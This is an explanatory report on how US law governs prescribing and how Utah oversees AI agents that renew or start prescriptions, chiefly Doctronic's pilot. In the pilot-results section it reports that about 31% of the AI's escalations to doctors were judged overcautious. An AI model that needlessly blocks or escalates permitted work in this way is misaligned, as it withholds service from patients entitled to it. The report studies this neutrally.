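# Human oversight of AI agents that prescribe medicines and do other licensed work: safeguards and responsibility

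## How prescribing is regulated and what human oversight of an AI agent can mean

An AI agent is software that carries out a task of several steps, including decisions and actions, with little or no human input at each step. Companies have begun to build agents for work that the law reserves for licensed people, and prescribing medicines is one of the earliest examples. In the United States, Utah has let a company called Doctronic test an agent that renews prescriptions, but *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person checks what the agent does and can correct or stop it. Some forms of oversight are much weaker than others, and which are good enough for a prescription depends on what the licensed person contributes to prescribing.

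### Why a prescription needs a licensed person

Federal law requires a prescription for lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure, but not for aspirin. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a drug needs a prescription if its toxicity, the way patients take it or the other precautions that go with it make it unsafe without the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law". A pharmacist may dispense such a drug only on a written prescription, on an oral one that the pharmacist promptly writes down and files, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. Dispensing a drug of this kind without a practitioner's order makes it "misbranded", so a licensed person's supervision is in effect one of the conditions under which the drug counts as safe.

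States mostly decide who is "licensed by law". Each has a Medical Practice Act and a medical board to enforce it. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes the practice of medicine as a privilege granted by the people of a state, not an inherent right. Boards do not tie the licence to a specialty, so a dermatologist may lawfully renew a prescription for a heart medicine.

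The dermatologist must meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably prudent professional would do in the same circumstances. This is the usual test of negligence when an injured patient sues, and it also matters to the boards. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists failure to meet the accepted standard of care as an example of unprofessional conduct, along with prescribing drugs in excess or without legitimate reason. A board can reprimand or fine a doctor, take away prescribing privileges, or revoke the licence. Lawsuits and board discipline are separate processes, and the Federation warns against inferring one from the other, since insurers sometimes settle a claim without anyone deciding who was at fault. A patient could in principle sue the company behind an AI agent, but the agent has no medical licence for a board to take away.

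In some US states, nurse practitioners, psychologists and pharmacists can prescribe as well as doctors. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Statement for the Record* (2023) defines scope of practice as the activities that a state authorises a professional with a given education, training or competency to perform. This scope varies a great deal. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) counts 27 states, plus Washington, D.C., where nurse practitioners may diagnose, treat and prescribe under a "full practice" model. In 2023 psychologists could prescribe in six states. Pharmacists can prescribe contraceptives in 37 of 51 jurisdictions, according to KFF's *Pharmacist Prescribing of Hormonal Contraception* (2026), sometimes on their own authority and sometimes under a statewide protocol that sets the conditions.

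Idaho's legislators had to decide how far to trust pharmacists, who have less training in diagnosis, to prescribe. According to *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority*, an account of the state's experience, they allowed it when no new diagnosis is necessary, when the condition is minor and usually clears up by itself, when a simple approved test can guide the diagnosis, or in an emergency. The case for letting an AI agent renew prescriptions before it may start them is similar, since somebody else has already made the diagnosis. The comparison is limited, though, because Idaho's pharmacists hold licences of their own.

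The law firm Quarles observes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state pharmacy and medical practice acts implicitly assume a licensed human prescriber. Oregon has gone further and, since January 2026, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices, while the states license professionals and regulate their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) notes that the FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, which is why a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed. An AI agent that prescribes fits badly into this division because it is a product that does a professional's work, and whether it needs FDA approval as a device is disputed.

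### The stricter rules for controlled substances

Federal law sets extra requirements for "controlled substances", which are medicines that carry a risk of misuse or dependence. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) gives the examples of Adderall for attention deficit disorder, Xanax for anxiety, and Ambien for insomnia. The law sorts controlled substances into numbered schedules, and Schedule II has the tightest rules for drugs that doctors can ordinarily prescribe.

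Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if an "individual practitioner" issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. That wording is hard to apply to software. The pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility", and one who knowingly fills an improper order can be penalized along with the person who wrote it. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes this as a system with at least two gatekeepers. Pharmacists also check ordinary prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, but for controlled substances federal regulation makes the second check an explicit legal duty.

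The rules also control how often a prescriber must reconsider a prescription. In the United States, *21 USC 829* forbids refills of Schedule II drugs, so each new supply requires a new prescription. Prescriptions for Schedule III and IV drugs allow up to five refills within six months, after which the practitioner must renew the prescription.

Congress added a further requirement in 2008, after 18-year-old Ryan Haight died from an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) recounts that Haight got the drug from an online pharmacy on the prescription of a doctor who had never examined him in person. The Ryan Haight Act required at least one in-person evaluation before a controlled substance is prescribed over the internet, with exceptions for certain kinds of telemedicine.

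The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended much of that requirement during the COVID-19 pandemic and has now written a permanent exception. Under a rule that DEA (2026) announced on 2 December, qualified practitioners can obtain a special registration from 1 January 2027 to prescribe Schedule III to V drugs by telemedicine without a prior in-person visit. Psychiatrists, hospice doctors and some other specialists can also prescribe Schedule II drugs this way. Practitioners who use the registration must search state databases of controlled prescriptions, including those of the states where they and the patient are located and of any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. DEA had also proposed a registration for telemedicine platforms, the companies that connect patients with prescribers, but left it out of the final rule. Regulators have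 therefore relaxed the demand for a physical meeting while still requiring a named, registered human prescriber.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man of 58 has taken lisinopril for three years and has a week of tablets left. After diagnosing high blood pressure, his doctor wrote an initial prescription with several refills, each of which the pharmacy could dispense without a new medical decision. He has used all the refills and now needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue a medicine he already takes. Tanner notes that a renewal generally requires a licensed prescriber and that pharmacists typically cannot provide one themselves. News reports and official documents often use "refill" for renewals too, which makes an AI renewal sound more clerical than it is.

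The process starts with a request, which the patient today makes by phone or through the practice's website. A member of staff then confirms the patient's identity and finds the old prescription. An agent can now do both tasks. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot confirms the user's identity and then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database.

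A doctor or nurse then takes his history, asking whether he feels dizzy when he stands up, whether he has developed a cough (a known side effect), what his blood pressure has been lately and whether he has been ill. An agent can ask the same questions, but it depends on his answers. It cannot notice that his lips are swollen, or take his blood pressure unless he owns a cuff. The history is more than a formality. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that patients who come back after six months have often had some change in their history or situation.

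Prescribing software already warns of interactions with other medicines, and the doctor decides which warnings matter. An agent could check the full list of medicines every time, without the fatigue that repeated warnings can cause in doctors. But it could miss interactions with anything not on the list, such as ibuprofen from a supermarket or a potassium-based salt substitute, both of which can be a problem with lisinopril.

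Lisinopril can raise blood potassium and affect the kidneys, so doctors order blood tests from time to time. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that renewals are relatively low-risk, but that an abnormal result might lead a clinician to adjust or stop a medicine. An agent with access to the results can instantly compare them with a threshold. But if the last test was two years ago, or is in hospital records the agent can't access, somebody has to decide whether to renew anyway, renew for a month and order a test, or refuse.

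This step, the decision, is the only one described so far that legally requires a licence. Receptionists, nurses and software already gather much of the information beforehand. Usually, the doctor reads this information and says yes or no. An agent could draft that answer for a doctor to approve, or give the answer itself.

Transmitting the prescription seems simple by comparison. The practice sends the order electronically to a pharmacy under the name and identifier of a licensed person, the prescriber of record. Software could send the order just as well, but it would still need to include a prescriber's name, because the federal labelling provision for dispensed prescriptions calls for that name on the label. Quarles asks how prescription records will show that an AI made the decision, and whether pharmacies will be able to tell.

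Last, a pharmacist checks the prescription and dispenses the tablets. This check is independent of the earlier steps and would remain in place even if an agent did all of them. It is also narrow, because a pharmacist can see an excessive dose or a clash with another medicine on file, but usually has neither the blood results nor the patient's answers to the questions about his health.

### Four forms of oversight

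Suppose an agent handles 10,000 prescription renewals a year and gets ten of them dangerously wrong. (These numbers are invented.) What happens to those ten depends on where in the process a human is involved.

With prior review, a professional approves each decision before it takes effect. It is the only form of oversight in which a human checks every order before it reaches the pharmacy. But the reviewer mostly sees what the agent has collected, so if the agent never asked about ibuprofen, the file shows no problem. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Reviewing 10,000 decisions takes more than 800 hours at five minutes each, but about 83 hours at thirty seconds each. Saving that time is a large part of the reason for using an agent, so there is always pressure to keep reviews short.

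In retrospective review, a professional checks every decision soon after it takes effect. This can find the same ten errors, but later, and how much the delay matters depends on the drug. A man with a week of lisinopril left may not have opened the new bottle when the reviewer phones the next morning. If someone with a penicillin allergy has just been prescribed a first course of it, the next morning may be too late. Retrospective review therefore suits renewals better than initial prescriptions.

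A sampling audit covers only a share of the decisions, and it doesn't protect the patients whose decisions go unchecked at the time. If a doctor checks 5% of decisions at random, there is roughly a 40% chance that the sample contains any of the ten errors. Even when 500 checked renewals turn up no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 patients in 10,000 (statisticians get this upper limit by dividing three by the sample size). Audits are good at finding mistakes that the agent makes repeatedly, so that engineers can correct them for later patients.

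With escalation only, no one routinely checks the agent's decisions. A human sees a case only when the agent stops and hands it over, either because the agent has classed the case as doubtful or because of a hard stop, a fixed rule such as "never renew if potassium is above this level". A hard stop applies whatever the agent would otherwise have decided, but it covers only dangers that someone has written a rule for, and it works only when the relevant figure is in the file. If the agent makes one of its ten errors without any sign of doubt and no rule catches it, the pharmacist is the last person who could catch the error.

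### Who can answer for what

Anyone who wants to let an agent prescribe has to decide which safeguards it needs and who is responsible when a patient comes to harm. These questions should be settled together, because a person can fairly be held responsible only for what they could have checked. A doctor who had the blood results and enough time, and approved the lisinopril anyway, is in much the same position as a doctor who renewed it without any AI. If a doctor's name is on 10,000 labels but they saw only 500 of the cases, they can't fairly be held responsible in the same way for the other 9,500.

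There is a reasonable case for holding people responsible for things they had no chance to inspect. The law sometimes does this already, as when an employer must pay for an employee's carelessness, which gives the employer a reason to hire and train well. By the same reasoning, a doctor who lends their name to an agent, or a company that sells one, might be held responsible for every prescription it issues. This reasoning is strongest for whoever can change or withdraw the agent, which will often be the company and seldom the doctor named on the label. It applies least to the pharmacist, who may not know that software made the decision and so would have no reason to check that order more carefully than any other.

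## Utah's Doctronic pilot: an AI that renews prescriptions

In October 2025 Utah signed a contract that lets Doctronic's AI agent renew prescriptions and sets out how doctors must check its work. Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. The agent was to start under prior review, then move to retrospective review and finally to a sampling audit, with more freedom at each step. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. By April most members of the state's medical board wanted the pilot suspended.

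### The rules that Utah relaxed

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes a named rule for one company and one product for a limited time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, which for Doctronic was the Division of Professional Licensing. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, and that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks. In exchange for the relaxed rule, the company accepts limits, safeguards and reporting duties. The Office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The agreement does not change federal law, including anything the FDA may require of the software.

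The contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), but all the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. In its main concession, the Division agrees not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The Division also accepts the AI's interview as meeting the telehealth rules on documenting a patient's history and symptoms, and exempts the AI from the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient.

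Another clause protects the doctor named on the prescription. The Division will not pursue this doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor relied on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and had no direct contact with the patient. A doctor could therefore be named on thousands of renewals without risking their licence for that alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for these doctors "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the clause. There is some justification for the protection, because the named doctor would see few of the cases in the later phases, but it also removes a good reason for a doctor to refuse to be named.

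Patients can still sue, because the agreement waives no legal remedy for anyone the AI harms, but it does not settle who would have to pay. In a JAMA Health Forum commentary, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, called the agreement murky on Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Courts have not worked out liability for medical AI, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to, Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

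### From request to pharmacy

The 58-year-old man with a week of lisinopril left could use Doctronic, since lisinopril is on its list. He would open the company's web application and create a free account. Before he goes further, Doctronic must tell him that he is dealing with generative AI, how it will use his data, and that he can complain to the Office. He would then prove his identity through an outside verification service, which stops people from collecting several supplies of a drug under different accounts.

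Next he photographs his pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name, and checks that the name matches his identity. If it doesn't, the process ends and he gets an email address for technical support. If it does, Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' prescription records. If Surescripts shows that a doctor changed his dose last month, the AI must escalate the case to a professional licensed in Utah instead of renewing the old dose.

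The AI then interviews him. It confirms what he takes and why, and asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, new symptoms, allergies, changes in his health, and anything else he takes, including supplements. Finally, it asks whether he has had the blood tests his medicine requires, but under the contract as signed, it does not need to see the results.

If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it refers the request to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. Medical Economics (2026) put the fee at $4, with a free video visit for patients whose requests the AI does not approve.

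The approved order goes to the pharmacy he chooses, and Doctronic must mark it clearly as coming from an AI. Quarles asked whether pharmacies will be able to tell, and in this pilot they will. A pharmacist with doubts can send the order back to one of Doctronic's doctors. The pharmacist's check may therefore be a little stronger than usual.

### The formulary

The formulary, the list of medicines the AI may handle, had 192 entries when the parties signed. It leaves out controlled substances. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company had also removed all injectable drugs for safety.

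Most of the drugs on the list are low-risk, as Mello has said, and many are about as harmless as medicines get, such as vitamin E, melatonin, fluoride and a stool softener. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and it originally included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself provoke dangerous rhythms. One entry combined a painkiller with butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. That is odd, because Doctronic described the scheme as focused on drugs with "low abuse potential".

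### Three phases, without pass marks

The contract sets the amount of human checking by counting patients. For the first 250, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system. (Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but both the contract and the state's later letter to the medical board require them to check all of them.)

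Doctronic must measure how often the AI approves requests, how often the reviewing doctor agrees with it (concordance), and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human. The contract sets no minimum score for any of these measures, so 80% concordance would satisfy its wording as well as 99% would. Utah set numerical thresholds in later pilots, which also raise the question of how much a sample of 250 can prove.

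Doctronic's advance evidence was a study of its own system, whose authors included Pavelle and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz. The study compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%, and the study found no clinical hallucinations. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

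The study is encouraging, but it covers urgent care, which is a different job from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care is mostly about diagnosing new illnesses, whereas the difficulty in a renewal is noticing that a drug which suited the patient last year no longer does. A system could be very good at recognising sinus infections and still miss that a patient's kidneys are slowly failing.

### The first five months

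In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget both reported on the state's data sheet, but neither gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The percentages are easy to confuse because they have different denominators, so it helps to apply them to an imaginary 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
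|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of all requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed with the renewal | 91% of the 720 | about 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed with the renewal | 97% of the 720 | about 698 |
| AI escalated the case to a doctor | 28% of all requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that escalation was right | 69% of the 280 | about 193 |
| Doctor thought escalation overcautious | 31% of the 280 | about 87 |

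When the first doctor did not agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the case and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, which raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

The 91% agreement rate is a fairer measure than the 97%, because Doctronic's procedure called in a second doctor only when the first had doubts. The second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. Even at 97% agreement, about 22 of the 720 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy against the judgement of two doctors if nobody had been checking. Those renewals were not necessarily dangerous, but a sampling audit would miss most of them.

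The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, gaps included. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful because careful doctors sometimes disagree about the same file, but it mainly reflects ordinary cases, since rare dangerous errors barely change an average. The agent imagined earlier, which gets ten renewals in 10,000 dangerously wrong, could still agree with reviewers 99.9% of the time. The American College of Physicians made a similar objection in a letter to the board's chair, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

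The seriousness of the disagreements matters more. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had graded them on a published scale of medical risk. Every case fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Office had only two monthly reports at that point, the company had supplied the gradings, and doctors had approved every prescription. An outside security test found potential weaknesses to deliberate misuse, though the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

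The state has since started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reports. As of 24 October 2026, the Office's FAQ included no findings from the evaluation.

There is even less evidence on benefits. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions. An AI that safely reduced that friction even a little could do a lot of good. But the Office had no robust evidence that Doctronic's AI did so, because it had postponed most measures of benefit to later phases. It had only anecdotes about the convenience of a service that works at night and in several languages.

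Nearly a third of the escalations looked unnecessary, and Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But a looser setting might also approve renewals in some of the 193 cases that the AI was right to escalate. The Office seemed to recognize this risk. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

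The board that licenses Utah's doctors learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter to the Office, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and strongly recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision based on the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, it warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

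The state answered within a day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, dated 20 April 2026. The directors of the Office and the Division refused to suspend the pilot because it was still in its first phase, in which a licensed doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the Office's director, Zach Boyd, had explained this to the board in March. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

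The state had the better argument about the immediate danger. As long as a doctor approves each renewal, patients get at least some of the clinical judgement that the board wanted for them, even if it comes from a stranger who has only the AI's notes. But the board objected to the plan to remove that review later, as well as to the current pilot. If a doctor's review keeps the pilot "at the standard of care", as the state wrote, it can't also be a reason to feel comfortable about removing that review. The directors said only that the AI must first show "consistent safety", and neither they nor the board said how much would be enough.

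The complaint about consultation was fair. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic said it would share its benchmark results with the state medical board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. Yet the board's letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, although the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier. The directors promised to involve the board more in future.

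The underlying disagreement was about what a renewal is. In its proposal, Doctronic called renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" and noted that clinicians often approve them without speaking to the patient. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the Office on 13 May that renewals are not an administrative exercise that is safe to automate, because they often depend on whether a patient's condition has changed. Both descriptions can be true, because most requests will be routine and the doctor is there for the few that aren't. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human", and argued that such systems should have to meet standards like those for doctors.

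### Does the AI need the patient's health record?

Critics had also objected that the AI works without the patient's medical records. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy has supplied, but not what a doctor thought of them. Suppose the man on lisinopril went into hospital with kidney trouble and a doctor there told him to stop taking it. His old prescription might still look active in the pharmacy data, and the AI would have no record of the doctor's instruction unless he mentioned it.

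The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It accepted that a full record can support a much better decision, and considered three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free video visit with one of its doctors. Option B would have Doctronic recommend these steps on the first or second visit, let patients decline, and record their reasons. Option C would change nothing.

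The Office chose Option B, arguing that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can supply an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. In the Office's view, requiring records for Doctronic would hold the AI to a higher standard and make access harder for people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate it cites. The Office also expected the extra safety to be modest, because the formulary already excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring".

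The formulary contradicts that last claim. It includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and doctors adjust its dose using blood tests. It also includes metformin for diabetes, lisinopril and spironolactone, all of which call for kidney or potassium checks. The memorandum itself mentions thyroid tests, and kidney tests for people on metformin, as examples of what a health record would add. The Office later proposes that patients on certain blood thinners should have current laboratory values on file before each release.

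The comparison with other renewals is better, but the Office, to its credit, acknowledges its weaknesses. Emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while an exchange of text messages with an AI offers neither advantage. The Office also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. Doctronic's renewals can take the doctor's place for several months, whereas a pharmacist's emergency refill is meant to last only until the patient can reach a doctor.

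Option A also would not have shut out people without a regular doctor, since they could have accepted the free video visit. It would have excluded only people who had no retrievable record and refused the visit. The Office treats this as a serious loss of access but does not estimate how many people would refuse.

It also relies on the fact that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase, but that reason will no longer apply once the phase ends. The pilot's results suggest that the records matter, because reviewers who hesitated over a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

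Some of the case for Option B remains. Records in the United States are scattered and often hard to retrieve, and a patient who gives up on a renewal and stops taking blood pressure tablets is worse off than one who renews on incomplete information. For antihistamines and vitamins, a compulsory record would be pointless. The sensible answer is probably to set the requirement drug by drug, and the end of the memorandum comes close to doing so:

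- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and escalate if any answer was yes. The first supply would last 30 days, and patients would need to see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that.
- For prednisone and similar steroids, the AI could never renew a short tapering course by itself. Long-term users of prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.
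- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, patients would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.
- Flecainide would come off the list altogether.

This is stricter than Option A for the blood thinners, because a video visit alone would not be enough. But the coverage is inconsistent. The new conditions leave out ticagrelor, which is on the formulary and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel. They also leave out furosemide, a stronger diuretic than chlorthalidone.

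The Office also found that Doctronic told users in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed to remove the malpractice waiver and lift the limit for renewals under the pilot.

### Changes to the pilot, and its uncertain status

The most important change concerns how the AI earns more freedom. According to the Office's FAQ, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Office must still approve the move. (Medical Economics had described the threshold as 250 per drug class as early as January, so the parties may have had this in mind before they amended the contract.)

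The change is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have allowed blood thinners to advance when doctors had hardly seen the AI handle them. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups the Office means, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance. The classes are still broad, however, and a good record with one heart drug is only limited evidence of how the AI will handle another.

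The Office has removed butalbital and flecainide from the formulary. It now meets regularly with a working group that the medical board set up to discuss AI proposals, and it says that outside evaluators will vet new ones. It is less clear what happened to Option B. The state's slides for the board list "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot but give no details, and the contract changes described in the FAQ do not include the requirement.

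Doctronic wants to expand. Pavelle hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the class that includes the popular weight-loss injections, once the system has proved safe, and has talked to regulators in Arizona. Mello had warned in JAMA Health Forum about this kind of "scope creep," in which a vendor may be able to change an AI system substantially after an institution has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's contract offers some protection, because Doctronic needs written approval to change its proposal. But the pressure on the state is also growing, and in its slides it asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. The same slides list Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

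The agreement's first year ended on 24 October 2026. By law, the Office had to grant or deny any extension request before then. It may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but Doctronic's contract provides for only one. On 24 October, the FAQ still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said any continuation was up to the Office, but it recorded no decision. The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported on it about seven months after launch, and Tanner also found that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

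## Later Utah pilots: the tests an AI must pass before doctors review less

Doctronic's contract fixed how many cases doctors had to review but set no score for the AI to reach. Utah has since signed agreements with four more companies and published pass marks for two of them, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Of the other two, August AI plans to renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness plans to treat pelvic floor problems with exercises. The pass marks are an improvement, but a pass proves less than it seems to, partly because the samples are small and partly because the marks mostly measure whether doctors agree with the AI rather than whether patients do well.

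### Renewals for psychiatric patients

Legion is a psychiatry clinic that combines licensed clinicians with AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Its agreement with Utah, which TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April, covers maintenance medicines such as SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant. According to the office's summary of the agreement, the AI cannot start a medicine, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Xanax) or antipsychotics. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year.

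The patient confirms their identity and prescription and answers a few questions. The AI must hand the case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. These triggers are well chosen. For example, an antidepressant can set off mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, and a patient who has become suicidal needs more help than a refill. But most of the triggers depend on what the patient chooses to report. A psychiatrist on a video call may notice that someone who claims to be fine is speaking very slowly, which a few questions in an app won't detect.

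Delay also has risks. People who suddenly run out of an SSRI can get withdrawal symptoms within days, and some relapse. The Office says most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care.

August AI makes a health companion app. On 8 October 2026, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that August AI's pilot had not begun. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ sets out common rules for all three renewal pilots. A doctor reviews every renewal until the company meets its benchmarks, but the FAQ gives no pass mark for August AI. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals of each medicine before they must see a clinician, and the company must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional.

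### Why a first prescription is a bigger step

To seek treatment for facial spots through Nolla's app, a patient proves their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. According to company figures in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the patient then receives a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a prescription, for $4.99 a month. The AI can only choose from treatments approved in advance.

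When the man on lisinopril asks for a renewal, a doctor has already diagnosed him and he has tolerated the drug for three years. The woman with spots has no diagnosis and no history with the treatment. The AI has to decide whether she has acne, and rosacea and several other rashes can look much like it in a photograph. If it gets the diagnosis wrong, any later renewal would rest on the same mistake. The Office accepts that starting a treatment carries "higher clinical responsibility" than continuing one.

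The danger, however, depends at least as much on the drug. Utah has in effect let Nolla's AI do a harder job with safer medicines, since it may prescribe only creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The wrong cream or gel will usually irritate the patient's skin and waste a few weeks, whereas a wrong renewal of the blood thinner apixaban could kill someone.

The agreement bars all oral medicines, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The AI must block or escalate requests from patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the permitted drugs. It must do the same for severe acne, which the Office defines as a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that commonly runs from 0 (clear skin) to 4 (severe).

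The state also seems to have learned from Doctronic, whose malpractice waiver the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found after launch. Under the Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it must send those terms to the Office before launch. Nolla also consulted the medical board before launch, and practising doctors and dermatologists reviewed the design.

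MTEC's *Expect Fitness* describes a company that streams exercise programs for pregnancy, recovery after birth and the pelvic floor. In Utah, its AI would assess adult women, screen their symptoms and design individual exercise and care plans, which is ordinarily a physical therapist's work. It will not prescribe drugs. The Office classes it with Nolla as a "care pathway" pilot because both AIs assess a new problem and choose a treatment. The exercises are mostly gentle, so the main risk is probably that the AI misses a symptom that calls for a doctor. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the announcement on 5 October, but this pilot had not started by 8 October either.

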